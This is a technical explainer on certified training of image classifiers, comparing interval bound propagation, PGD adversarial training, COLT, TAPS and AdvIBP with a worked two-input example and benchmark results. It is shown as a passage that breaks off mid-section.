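# Certified training that bounds a network's early layers and attacks its later layers

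## Why would anyone bound one part of a network and attack the other?

Certified training methods train neural networks, usually image classifiers, so that a computer can afterwards prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. They are a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but that a network gets wrong. Adversarial examples are easy to produce. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misread 0.65% of the test images. The error rose to 27.72% when an attacker could shift every pixel by up to a tenth of its range, and to 99.57% when the limit was a fifth.

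A network is a chain of layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. A ReLU layer then replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer outputs the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Most certified training treats the chain as one piece, but COLT (2020) and later TAPS and STAPS (2023) split it in two. COLT and TAPS compute a region that contains everything the early layers can produce from the allowed inputs, then search that region for the point that most harms the later layers' output. STAPS does the same but starts from a smaller box of inputs, chosen by an attack on the whole network, so its region can miss some of what the early layers can produce. Bounding and attacking are opposite ways of estimating the same quantity, and the case for combining them rests on how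 each fails when applied to the whole network.

### The worst case, and three ways to score a network

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the most by which each input value may change. For colour photographs a typical choice is 2/255, two brightness steps on the usual scale of 255. The worst-case loss of an image is the highest loss that any change within this radius can cause, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The methods here use the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the logit differences, meaning each wrong class's logit minus the true class's:

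loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(logit difference)), with the sum running over the wrong classes.

If every logit difference is negative, the network has classified the input correctly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem, and later work has kept the form. The trainer looks for weights θ that solve

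min over θ of the average, over labelled examples (x, y), of { max over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change δ to one image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss at the damaged image. Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. In the worst case, the time known algorithms need grows extremely fast with the size of the network, and training would have to solve the problem again for every image in every pass through the data. Every practical method therefore replaces the inner maximum with an estimate, which can be too high or too low.

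Researchers score the finished network in three ways. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack fails to find a damaging change. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no allowed change alters the correct answer. The share of inputs on which the network is robust lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy, and often nobody knows it exactly.

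The proofs depend on soundness. A bound, or a training loss, is sound if it is never below the true worst case. When a sound upper bound on every logit difference is negative, the image is safe, because the true values cannot be higher. An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable at an image, but its failure doesn't prove that the image is safe.

### Estimating from below: projected gradient descent

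The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the allowed set, computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves every value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the allowed range:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + η · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)) ),

where Π is the clipping, or projection. After some number of steps the trainer updates the weights on the point that the attack has reached. Since that point is an allowed input, its loss can equal the worst case but never exceed it. PGD gives a lower estimate.

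How far the loss found by the attack falls below the true maximum is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues later gave an example, using a small network that looked robust at ε = 0.1. On an image of a handwritten eight, 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts never changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found an allowed version of the image that the network classified as a two.

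### Estimating from above: interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. After each layer the result is a box, one interval per neuron, that contains every value the neurons can take. The first box is simply the input plus or minus ε. For an affine layer it is convenient to describe a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u by its centre and radius,

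c = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2,

and the output box then has

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The centre moves as any point would. The radius takes absolute values because each input is free to move in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. The new bounds are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the rule there is to apply it to the two ends: l becomes max(0, l) and u becomes max(0, u).

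At the end of the chain, the trainer puts the upper bound of each logit difference into the cross-entropy formula. The resulting IBP loss is sound, and it takes little compute because it adds only two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per epoch for IBP training, 8.5 seconds for PGD training with seven steps, and 1.5 seconds for ordinary training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

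### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and a first layer that computes

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

There are two classes, so there is a single logit difference:

d = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + 1) − 2.5.

A negative d means a correct classification.

The true maximum of d can be calculated by hand. If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, then z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, z₁ + z₂ equals that one, which is also at most 2. The second ReLU term can only lower d, so d is at most 2 − 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.5 attains this value, with z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1.5. Because the maximum is negative, the network is correct on the whole square.

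In the same calculation with IBP, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, and ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2]. The box for (z₁, z₂) therefore has centre (1, 1) and radius 1 in each direction. After the next affine layer, z₁ + z₂ has centre 2 and radius 2, and z₁ − z₂ + 1 has centre 1 and radius 2.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
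| ReLU(z₁ + z₂) | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| ReLU(z₁ − z₂ + 1) | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| d | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−5.5, 1.5] |

The upper bound on d is 4 − 0 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so IBP cannot certify a network that is in fact robust.

The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are each exact, but the box omits the relation between them. Only the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2, and only (1, −1) gives z₂ = 2, so no input gives both. The box still contains the corner (2, 2), where z₁ + z₂ is 4. If we add the missing constraint that z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, the IBP arithmetic gives 2 − 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, the true upper end of d. (The lower end of d, which plays no part in certification, is loose for another reason: IBP pairs the smallest value of the first term with the largest value of the second, and no input produces both.) A zonotope, the shape that COLT uses, can keep some of this dependence.

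In contrast to IBP, PGD can underestimate the worst case on the same network. From the starting point (0.5, 0), where d is −2.5, steps of 0.25 lead to (0.75, −0.25) and then to (1, −0.5), the true maximum. But if the random start is (0, 0.5), the attack never moves. In the half of the square where x₂ is larger than x₁, z₂ is zero and d is constant at z₁ − (z₁ + 1) − 2.5 = −3.5, so the gradient is zero. The loss is 0.03 at the stalled attack's point, compared with a true worst case of 0.47 and an IBP bound of 1.70. More restarts would solve the problem here, but nobody can be sure that they have solved it in a network with thousands of inputs.

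### What each kind of error does to training

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same seven-layer network in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. Ordinary training gave a natural accuracy of 91.27%. PGD training gave a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero. The verifier failed on all of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each. IBP training gave a natural accuracy of 67.49%. Its adversarial accuracy was 56.10% and its certified accuracy was 55.99%, so nearly every image that resisted the attack was also provably safe.

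The way a verifier works helps explain why it fails on the PGD network. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes MN-BaB, a complete verifier, meaning one that can prove every true robustness property given enough time. MN-BaB computes sound bounds that are tighter than boxes. Where these are not tight enough to decide the property, it picks an unstable ReLU (one whose input interval contains both negative and positive values), splits the problem into a negative-input case and a positive-input case, and bounds each separately. Within each case that ReLU is linear and causes no error.

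On the toy network, this is the argument about the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and four cases suffice. Each further split can double the number of cases, so whether a proof is feasible depends largely on the number of unstable ReLUs. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, counted them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. In a PGD-trained network, 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable over the allowed region, compared with 1.18% in an IBP-trained one. They used box bounds for the count, so part of the 65.5% comes from loose intervals rather than neurons that actually switch. Even so, the PGD-trained network is much harder to verify. Newer verifiers keep the same basic design, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about choosing which neuron to split next.

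IBP-trained networks have low accuracy for a different reason. An optimizer can reduce the IBP loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the boxes fit better, and the second method restricts what the network can compute. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) derives the restriction for two affine layers with no ReLU between them. IBP is exact there only if, for each pair of an input and an output, every path through the hidden layer contributes with the same sign. The toy network breaks this rule because x₂ reaches z₁ + z₂ with weight +1 through z₁ and weight −1 through z₂. When both neurons are active, the two contributions cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values. Avoiding such cancellations leaves a network little freedom. If the product of the two weight matrices is a d × d matrix with no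 zero entries, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

The same study measured how close trained networks come to this condition. It used tightness, which is the radius of the smallest possible output box divided by the radius that IBP computes, so 1 means no error. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, PGD training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a natural accuracy of 81.2%, while IBP training gave a tightness of 0.803 and a natural accuracy of 63.0%. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network reached a tightness of 0.977 and a natural accuracy of 42.2%. The loss of accuracy caused by training against bounds that overstate the worst case is called over-regularization.

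Training the whole network with more precise relaxations has mostly given worse results than training with IBP's boxes, even though one would expect tighter bounds to help. Müller and colleagues, citing earlier work by Jovanović and others, attribute the worse results to the harder optimization problems that precise bounds create. PGD and IBP, despite their faults, both give losses that networks can learn from.

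### Cutting the network in two

The designer combines bounding and attack by choosing a split point in the network. The layers before it form the bounded segment. A bounding method such as IBP carries the allowed inputs through these layers and computes the latent region, a set at the split point that contains every activation reachable from those inputs. The layers after it form the attacked segment. PGD searches the latent region for a point that gives these layers a high loss, and training then lowers the loss at that point, called the latent adversarial example, which may not correspond to any real input. Bounding and attack have errors of opposite sign, so combining them partly cancels the errors. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers widen a box by a factor of between 10 and 100, so stopping the boxes early avoids much of the exaggeration. The remaining exaggeration pushes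 the estimate up, and the attack's failure to find the worst point in the region pushes it down. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, built TAPS on this partial cancellation. The errors are not guaranteed to balance for a given image, so the estimate can be too high or too low (on the toy network, as the account of TAPS will show, it lands between −0.5 and 1.5).

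Attacking hidden activations is an older and broader idea, usually called latent adversarial training, but it differs from COLT and TAPS in how the attacked region is chosen. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move the activations of one layer anywhere within a ball around their normal values, and tried several radii. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, scaled the radius to the average shift that attacks on the input had caused at that layer. Either ball may leave out activations that an allowed input can produce, because a radius picked by hand has no fixed relation to the pixels and the largest shift can exceed the average. This was not a problem for Casper and colleagues, who wanted robustness to unanticipated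 failures, such as hidden triggers planted in the training data, and had no particular ε to defend. COLT and TAPS calculate the latent region from ε so that it contains every reachable activation, and the loss would therefore be sound if the attack always found the worst point in that region.

The attack gives no such assurance, so a low training loss does not prove that the finished network is robust. A separate verifier has to certify it, one test image at a time. Mao and colleagues trained one MNIST network at ε = 0.3 on the latent-attack loss alone. Its adversarial accuracy was 94.5%, about a point higher than that of an IBP-trained network, but the verifier MN-BaB certified only 17.5% of the images it examined. The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy was 93.15%. MN-BaB averaged 817 seconds per image on the latent-attack network, compared with 2.3 seconds on the IBP-trained one,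 and reached a two-day limit before it could finish the latent-attack network's test set.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For one of their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 44.12% of test images with interval bounds and 50.02% with a much slower exact solver. They gave the solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a fallback method that needed less computation, and they counted the image as a failure if that didn't resolve it either.

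## How does COLT train a network layer by layer?

COLT stands for convex layerwise adversarial training. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, describe it as a verifier and an adversary working on the same network. The verifier computes a convex latent region, and the adversary searches that region for points that the later layers misclassify. Any such point would block a proof of robustness, so training adjusts those layers to classify it correctly.

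The split point starts at the input and moves one layer deeper at each stage of training. In the first stage, the bounded segment is empty and the method is close to plain adversarial training. Once the split point has passed a layer, that layer's weights stay fixed.

### The stages

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) rebuilt COLT to compare it with their own method in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. The CIFAR-10 network they list for ε = 2/255 has three convolutional layers (affine layers that apply the same small filters across the image), a fully connected layer of 250 neurons, and an output layer. A ReLU follows every layer except the last, so there are four ReLU layers and training has four stages.

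| Stage | Frozen layers | Where the attack searches | ReLU layers in the attacked segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the input box | 4 |
| 1 | first convolution | output of the first ReLU layer | 3 |
| 2 | first two convolutions | output of the second ReLU layer | 2 |
| 3 | all three convolutions | output of the third ReLU layer | 1 |

At stage 0, the trainer updates every weight, using PGD to attack the input pixels. At stage 1, it freezes the first convolution and computes the latent region at that layer's output. PGD starts from a random point in this region and moves to increase the loss, and the trainer updates the remaining layers on the point it reaches. Stages 2 and 3 each repeat this one layer deeper, until only the fully connected layer and the output layer are still being trained. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reused the procedure with a different loss in *Improving the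 Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, with 200 epochs per stage (800 in total) and eight steps per attack.

Freezing the early weights simplifies the optimization because it also fixes the region for a given input. Training therefore doesn't require computing how the region would change with those weights.

### Carrying a zonotope to the split point

COLT's latent region is a zonotope, the set of all points

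a + Ae, with every entry of e between −1 and 1.

Here a is the centre and A is a matrix. Each column of A is a direction in which the point can move, and neurons with non-zero entries in the same column move together. This is how a zonotope represents that two neurons depend on the same input. In a box, each column moves only one neuron, so a box cannot represent these dependencies.

At the input, a is the image and A is ε times the identity matrix. An affine layer transforms the zonotope exactly:

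a′ = Wa + b and A′ = WA.

IBP takes the absolute values of the weights at this step, so terms with opposite signs can no longer cancel. The zonotope rule keeps the signs and takes absolute values only when computing an interval for a single neuron. That interval is centered at the neuron's entry of a, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's row of A.

ReLU is harder, because it bends the set and a zonotope cannot follow the bend. Take a neuron with value p and bounds l and u. If l is at least 0, nothing changes, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If the neuron is unstable, the rule encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a sloping strip. With slope s = u/(u − l), the true output always lies between sp and sp − sl, so the rule replaces the output with

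sp + h + h·e_new, where h = −ul / (2(u − l)).

The new variable e_new, also between −1 and 1, stands for the unknown position inside the strip. Each unstable ReLU introduces one such variable, which adds a column to A.

The two-input network from the previous section makes a good test. Its inputs are x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two sums entering the first ReLU layer are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, each in [−2, 2]. Both neurons are unstable, with s = 2/4 = 0.5 and h = 4/8 = 0.5. The rule gives

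z₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃,

z₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄.

When the next layer adds them, the e₂ terms cancel and leave 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄, which is at most 3. The box gives an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2.

| Quantity | True set | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| z₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| z₁ + z₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] |
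| z₁ − z₂ + 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| Area in the (z₁, z₂) plane | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The zonotope is looser in other directions. It lets z₁ fall to −1, although a ReLU can't output a negative number, because the lower edge of the strip is below zero wherever p is negative. Its area is 7, compared with 4 for the box and 2 for the true set. Neither shape contains the other, so which one is tighter depends on which combination of outputs the later layers use. In this network they use the sum, which the zonotope bounds more tightly.

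### Searching inside the zonotope

PGD has to return to the allowed set after each step. This is easy for a box, because the attack clips each value separately. For a zonotope, finding the nearest allowed point is itself an optimization problem, which the trainer would have to solve at every step for every image.

COLT avoids the problem by searching over e instead of over the activations. Every e in the cube gives a point of the zonotope, and every point of the zonotope comes from some e in the cube, so nothing is lost. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the chain rule gives Aᵀg as the gradient with respect to e. The step, as Xu and colleagues write it, is

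e ← clip(e + α·Aᵀg, −1, 1), followed by z = a + Ae,

where α is the step size. The allowed set for e is a cube, so the projection is again just clipping. (Clipping finds the nearest point of the cube, which need not map to the nearest point of the zonotope. The attack only needs to stay inside.)

On the small network, the attack starts at e = 0, where z = (0.5, 0.5) and the logit difference d is −2.5. It follows the gradient of d with α = 0.5, and the first two steps take e to (1, −1, 0, 1) and d to 0. The gradient would then push e₁ and e₄ past 1, so clipping keeps them at 1 while e₃ rises by 0.25 per step. After six steps in total, the attack reaches e = (1, −1, 1, 1), where z = (1, 2) and d = 0.5.

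That is the highest value of d in the zonotope, and it is positive, so the latent adversarial example is misclassified. No real input produces this example, because its z₁ + z₂ is 3, and the sum never exceeds 2 for real inputs. The estimate of 0.5 lies between the true maximum of −0.5 and the 1.5 that IBP gives for the whole network. An exact search of the box would also give 0.5. The box's extra corner at (2, 2) doesn't raise the maximum, because the second ReLU term subtracts 1 there.

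### The loss within a stage

Moving the attack from one layer to the next changes the training problem abruptly, because the new region is looser than the old one. COLT therefore blends the two. De Palma and colleagues write the loss at stage j as

κ·[latent loss at split j + ρⱼ·R] + (1 − κ)·[latent loss at split j − 1] + λ·(sum of absolute weights).

The weight κ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first part of the stage, so training moves gradually from the previous stage's loss to the new one. Stage 0 has no previous attack, so training starts with the loss on the unperturbed image.

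The two other terms are meant to make the network easier to bound. R applies to the layer just after the split, which the trainer will freeze next. For each neuron in that layer with bounds l and u before the ReLU, R adds max(0, −l)·max(0, u). This product is zero if the neuron is stable and otherwise equals the area of the strip that encloses the ReLU, so lowering R shrinks or removes the strips. In the small network, each first-layer neuron contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The last term penalizes large weights, which widen any set that passes through them.

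The trainer also computes each region for a radius larger than the certification target, between 1.05 and 1.512 times as large in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This gives some margin but adds to the tuning. Each stage can have its own radius, ρⱼ and learning rate. Balunovic and Vechev tuned these for the first stage, then changed them from one stage to the next by fixed amounts that were also tunable.

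### Making the widths affordable

Both the ReLU rule and R use the bounds l and u, which depend on the row sums of |A|. In a real network, A is very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and the first ReLU layer of the network above has 32,768 neurons. If all those neurons were unstable, A would have 32,768 rows and 35,840 columns after that layer, or over a billion entries for a single image.

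COLT estimates the sum of the absolute values in each row of A with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If the entries of a row are multiplied by independent standard Cauchy draws and the products are added, the result is distributed like one standard Cauchy draw multiplied by the row's sum of absolute values. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy draw has a median of 1, so COLT repeats the draw many times and takes the median absolute result as its estimate. It never has to build A, because it can send the random vectors through the layers much as it would a batch of images.

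An estimate can be too low. The interval then omits values that the neuron can take, and the zonotope built on it can omit reachable activations. COLT's training region therefore contains the reachable set only approximately. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because certification is a separate computation.

### Certifying the result

Xu and colleagues describe the certification procedure, which they took over from COLT. For each test image the verifier first tries linear relaxations, which are cheap and replace each ReLU with straight-line bounds. If those fail, it turns to mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a kind of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. One binary variable b can describe a ReLU with output z and bounds l and u exactly:

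z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ p − l·(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces z = p, and setting b = 0 forces z = 0. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe a triangle around the ReLU. This triangle has half the area of the zonotope's strip and is easy to optimize over.

The verifier first encodes the last layer this way. If it still can't prove the image robust, it adds up to 50 binary variables for the ReLU layer after the last convolution and uses triangles for the rest. If none of these attempts succeeds, the image counts as uncertified, even if it is robust.

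The small network needs the binary variables because, with triangles on its first layer, z₁ + z₂ can still reach 3 and d can still reach 0.5, however exactly the solver treats the second layer. Two binary variables, one for z₁ and one for z₂, separate the four sign cases and lower the maximum of d to −0.5. This is instant with two neurons, but the layer after the last convolution in the CIFAR-10 network has 8,192. Fifty binary variables cover very little of that layer, and even 50 can produce a huge number of cases. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020) states on its code page that COLT requires the commercial solver Gurobi. It warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days and suggests dividing them among several machines.

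### Results, reruns and training time

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev reported 78.4% natural accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy for COLT, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method. Gaining more than six points on both measures is unusual, because methods that raise certified accuracy normally lower natural accuracy. At ε = 8/255, COLT reached 51.7% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy.

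Two other groups have rerun COLT. De Palma and colleagues measured the training times below on one graphics processor, using both the original code and their own port to a different software library.

| Radius | Run | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Balunovic and Vechev | 78.4% | 60.5% | 48 hours |
| 2/255 | Xu and colleagues | 80.0% | 58.6% or 59.6% | not given |
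| 2/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 78.4% | 61.9% | 8.5 hours |
| 8/255 | Balunovic and Vechev | 51.7% | 27.5% | 12.5 hours |
| 8/255 | Xu and colleagues | 51.3% | 26.7% | not given |
| 8/255 | De Palma and colleagues | 51.9% | 28.7% | 2.9 hours |

The results hold up well, though Xu and colleagues report two different certified accuracies for their 2/255 rerun. De Palma and colleagues think their higher certified accuracy probably comes from a better verifier rather than better training. Their verifier used branch-and-bound for up to half an hour per image.

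COLT is often criticized for taking two days to train, which is a fair complaint for a network with only four ReLU layers. But the port ran 5.7 times faster at 2/255, so much of the training time was due to the implementation. The port also replaced the median in the Cauchy estimate with a geometric mean, because medians were slow in the new library. The number of stages still grows with the depth of the network, which no port can change.

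De Palma and colleagues also compared COLT with their own method, IBP-R, which has no stages and no latent attack. IBP-R runs PGD on an input box 2.1 times as wide as the target radius and adds an area penalty like R, computed with IBP, for all layers at once. At 2/255 it matched COLT, with 78.2% natural and 62.0% certified accuracy, after 2.6 hours of training. At 8/255 it certified 27.9%, slightly below COLT's 28.7%. De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test set, which they describe as common practice, but ran COLT with its published settings, so the comparison may slightly favor IBP-R. Even so, it suggests that a latent attack isn't needed to reach COLT's accuracy at 2/255.

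Both methods do worse than plain bound-based training at 8/255. An improved form of IBP that De Palma and colleagues cite had already reached 34.4% certified accuracy at that perturbation size, though on a network with about eight times as many parameters.

### Does each stage help?

Xu and colleagues certified their COLT network at 2/255 with the weights saved after each stage. The certified accuracy was 40.0% after the first stage, which is adversarial training with the two regularizers, and rose to 48.2%, 57.7% and 59.6% after the three latent stages. Some of this gain of almost twenty points may come from training four times as long, since they report no run that spent all 800 epochs on the first stage.

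Their own contribution was a change to the loss. Certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly, but COLT trains on every image in the same way. For images that the network currently misclassified, they tried training it to keep its wrong answer throughout the region. The attack then succeeded on far fewer correctly classified training images, but natural accuracy dropped severely.

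The version they kept leaves the true labels unchanged and adds a penalty for differences (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the network's output probabilities on the image and on the latent adversarial example. The penalty is multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class, so it is weighted most heavily for images that the network gets wrong. This term raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 62.8%, with natural accuracy of 77.7%. Weighting all images equally gave a certified accuracy of 60.8%, so the emphasis on misclassified images accounts for about two points. At 8/255, certified accuracy with the new loss was 29.8%, but natural accuracy fell to 47.6%.

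After the first stage, training with the new loss reached 54.1%, 14 points ahead of COLT, but by the last stage its lead had shrunk to about three points. A better loss on the input attack seems to provide early in training much of the improvement that COLT gets from its later stages.

### What the frozen layers cannot learn

The standing objection to COLT is that training on the latent loss never changes the layers that determine the latent region. Suppose the trainer has frozen the first layer of the small network. The zonotope is now fixed, and training can only adapt the later layers to it. It could, for example, lower the constant at the end of d from −2.5 to −3.1. The worst d in the zonotope would fall from 0.5 to −0.1, and the latent loss from 0.97 to 0.64. But the true maximum would fall by the same amount, from −0.5 to −1.1, so the bound would still overstate it by exactly 1. The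 network would be more robust on this image and do somewhat worse on images of the other class, but its bounds would be no tighter.

The penalty R is a partial answer. Each layer feels it during the stage before its own freezing, and only then, because R's gradient reaches no other layer. After that, nothing that happens further on can correct it. R is also a crude guide. It charges for unstable neurons by area, whether or not the looseness they cause ever leads to a wrong classification. (TAPS, in 2023, let both segments train together, so that the loss at the latent point could shape the bounds as well.)

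Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, ran into the same difficulty in experiments with latent attacks. When the region was loose, they easily found strong latent adversarial examples, which lay far from the region's boundary. They concluded that lowering the latent adversarial loss alone does not guarantee tighter bounds. They also pointed out that COLT's regularizers do not guarantee tighter bounds either and need coefficients set by hand. They give no measurements for the observation about loose regions, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

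Their method, AdvIBP, puts the bounds into the loss directly. At each update it computes two losses for the whole network, one from a quick single-step attack on the input and the other from IBP. The gradients of these losses often differ. When they point in broadly the same direction, AdvIBP steps along the direction midway between them. When they conflict, it prioritizes one loss and follows that loss's gradient, after removing the part that would raise the other loss. It chooses which loss to prioritize by comparing a measure of the attack's strength with a threshold that becomes stricter over time. The attack loss dominates early in training and the IBP loss later. AdvIBP computes the weights on the two gradients from running averages of past updates, because weights computed from the current batch would bias the step.

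The results depend strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AdvIBP's largest network had a certified accuracy of 33.4%, about six points above COLT's, and a natural accuracy of 47.1%. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 48.3% and its natural accuracy 59.4%, both far below COLT's. Fan and Li suspect that at small radii the IBP loss takes away too much of the network's capacity to learn, which amounts to over-regularization. The two methods also used different networks and verifiers. AdvIBP's certified figures rest on interval bounds alone, so a more precise verifier might raise them, but it would not change the natural accuracy.

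Fan and Li also tried COLT's layerwise schedule on top of AdvIBP, freezing one layer at a time and attacking at its output. This lowered the verified error further, mostly in the first two layers, but the network was already competitive before they froze any layer. With 3,200 epochs per layer, training the largest CIFAR-10 network took about six days on four graphics processors.

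## How does TAPS estimate the worst-case loss?

Like COLT, TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) bounds the early layers and attacks the later ones. But it keeps the split point fixed and updates both segments at every training step, so it has no stages and no frozen layers. Updating both segments together requires a rule for passing gradients from the latent adversarial examples back to the bounds (the gradient connector, explained in the next section). It also requires an estimate of the worst-case loss, which TAPS computes in the forward pass.

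### The forward pass

For each image, Mao and colleagues use IBP to propagate the input box of radius ε through the bounded segment. This gives a latent box, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each activation at the split point. PGD then searches this box once per wrong class for the point where the attacked segment gives that class the largest logit difference. With ten classes, this produces nine latent adversarial examples per image. Their nine logit differences go into the cross-entropy formula in place of the nine upper bounds that IBP training would use.

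The *taps* module of CTRAIN, a software library for certified training, is one implementation of the search. Each attack starts at a random point in the latent box. Each step moves every activation by a fixed fraction of its own interval, in the direction that raises the logit difference, and clips any value that leaves its interval. The steps must scale with the intervals because the intervals of a latent box differ in width, whereas every pixel has the same ε. By default, an attack takes 20 steps. The first five each cover a fifth of the interval, which is enough to cross the whole box. The step size then shrinks to a fifth, and shrinks again after the seventh step, so later steps make only fine adjustments. The code keeps the best point that each attack visits.

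### One attack per wrong class

Ordinary PGD training attacks each image once and maximizes the cross-entropy loss directly. TAPS could do the same in the latent box. Write dᵢ(z) for the logit difference of wrong class i at the latent point z. The loss from a single attack, which Mao and colleagues call the single-estimator loss, is

L_single = max over z in [l, u] of ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ(z))).

The multi-estimator loss, which TAPS uses, is

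L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in [l, u] of dᵢ(z))).

The two formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. The first uses one point for all the wrong classes, while the second uses a separate point for each.

The distinction matters because the point with the highest cross-entropy loss can be one that the network classifies correctly. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and the latent box can produce only three pairs of logit differences: (−0.1, −0.1), (0.2, −3) and (−3, 0.2). The first pair has the highest loss, 1.03, because both wrong classes have logits close to that of the correct class. But both differences are negative, so the classification is correct. The other two pairs are misclassifications, yet each has a loss of only 0.82. A single attack that finds the highest loss therefore returns the correctly classified point, and training doesn't use the other two. The multi-estimator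 loss combines the largest difference for each wrong class into (0.2, 0.2), which has a loss of 1.24.

A verifier also works class by class, since it has to show that every logit difference stays below zero. CTBENCH gives this match as the reason for the separate attacks. The combined pair (0.2, 0.2) may not correspond to any single latent point, so the multi-estimator loss overestimates the worst-case loss slightly more than the single-estimator loss does when both searches are perfect. The multi-estimator loss also multiplies the number of attacks by the number of wrong classes.

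Mao and colleagues compared the two losses on MNIST at ε = 0.3. When the attacked segment contained three ReLU layers, certified accuracy was 93.03% with separate attacks and 92.91% with a single attack. With six ReLU layers, it was 92.70% and 92.41%. These gains are small, and natural accuracy hardly changed. With only one ReLU layer, training with a single attack collapsed every time, and the network ended with 31.47% natural accuracy. Separate attacks at the same split gave 97.94% natural accuracy and 93.62% certified accuracy, the best certified result in the comparison. The main benefit of separate attacks on MNIST was therefore that they made training work at this split. Mao and colleagues conclude that separate attacks make training more stable, but do not explain the collapse.

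### The estimate on the small network

The two-input network from the earlier sections has a single wrong class, so both losses give the same result there. Splitting it after the first ReLU layer gives a latent box in which z₁ and z₂ each range over [0, 2]. The attacked segment computes

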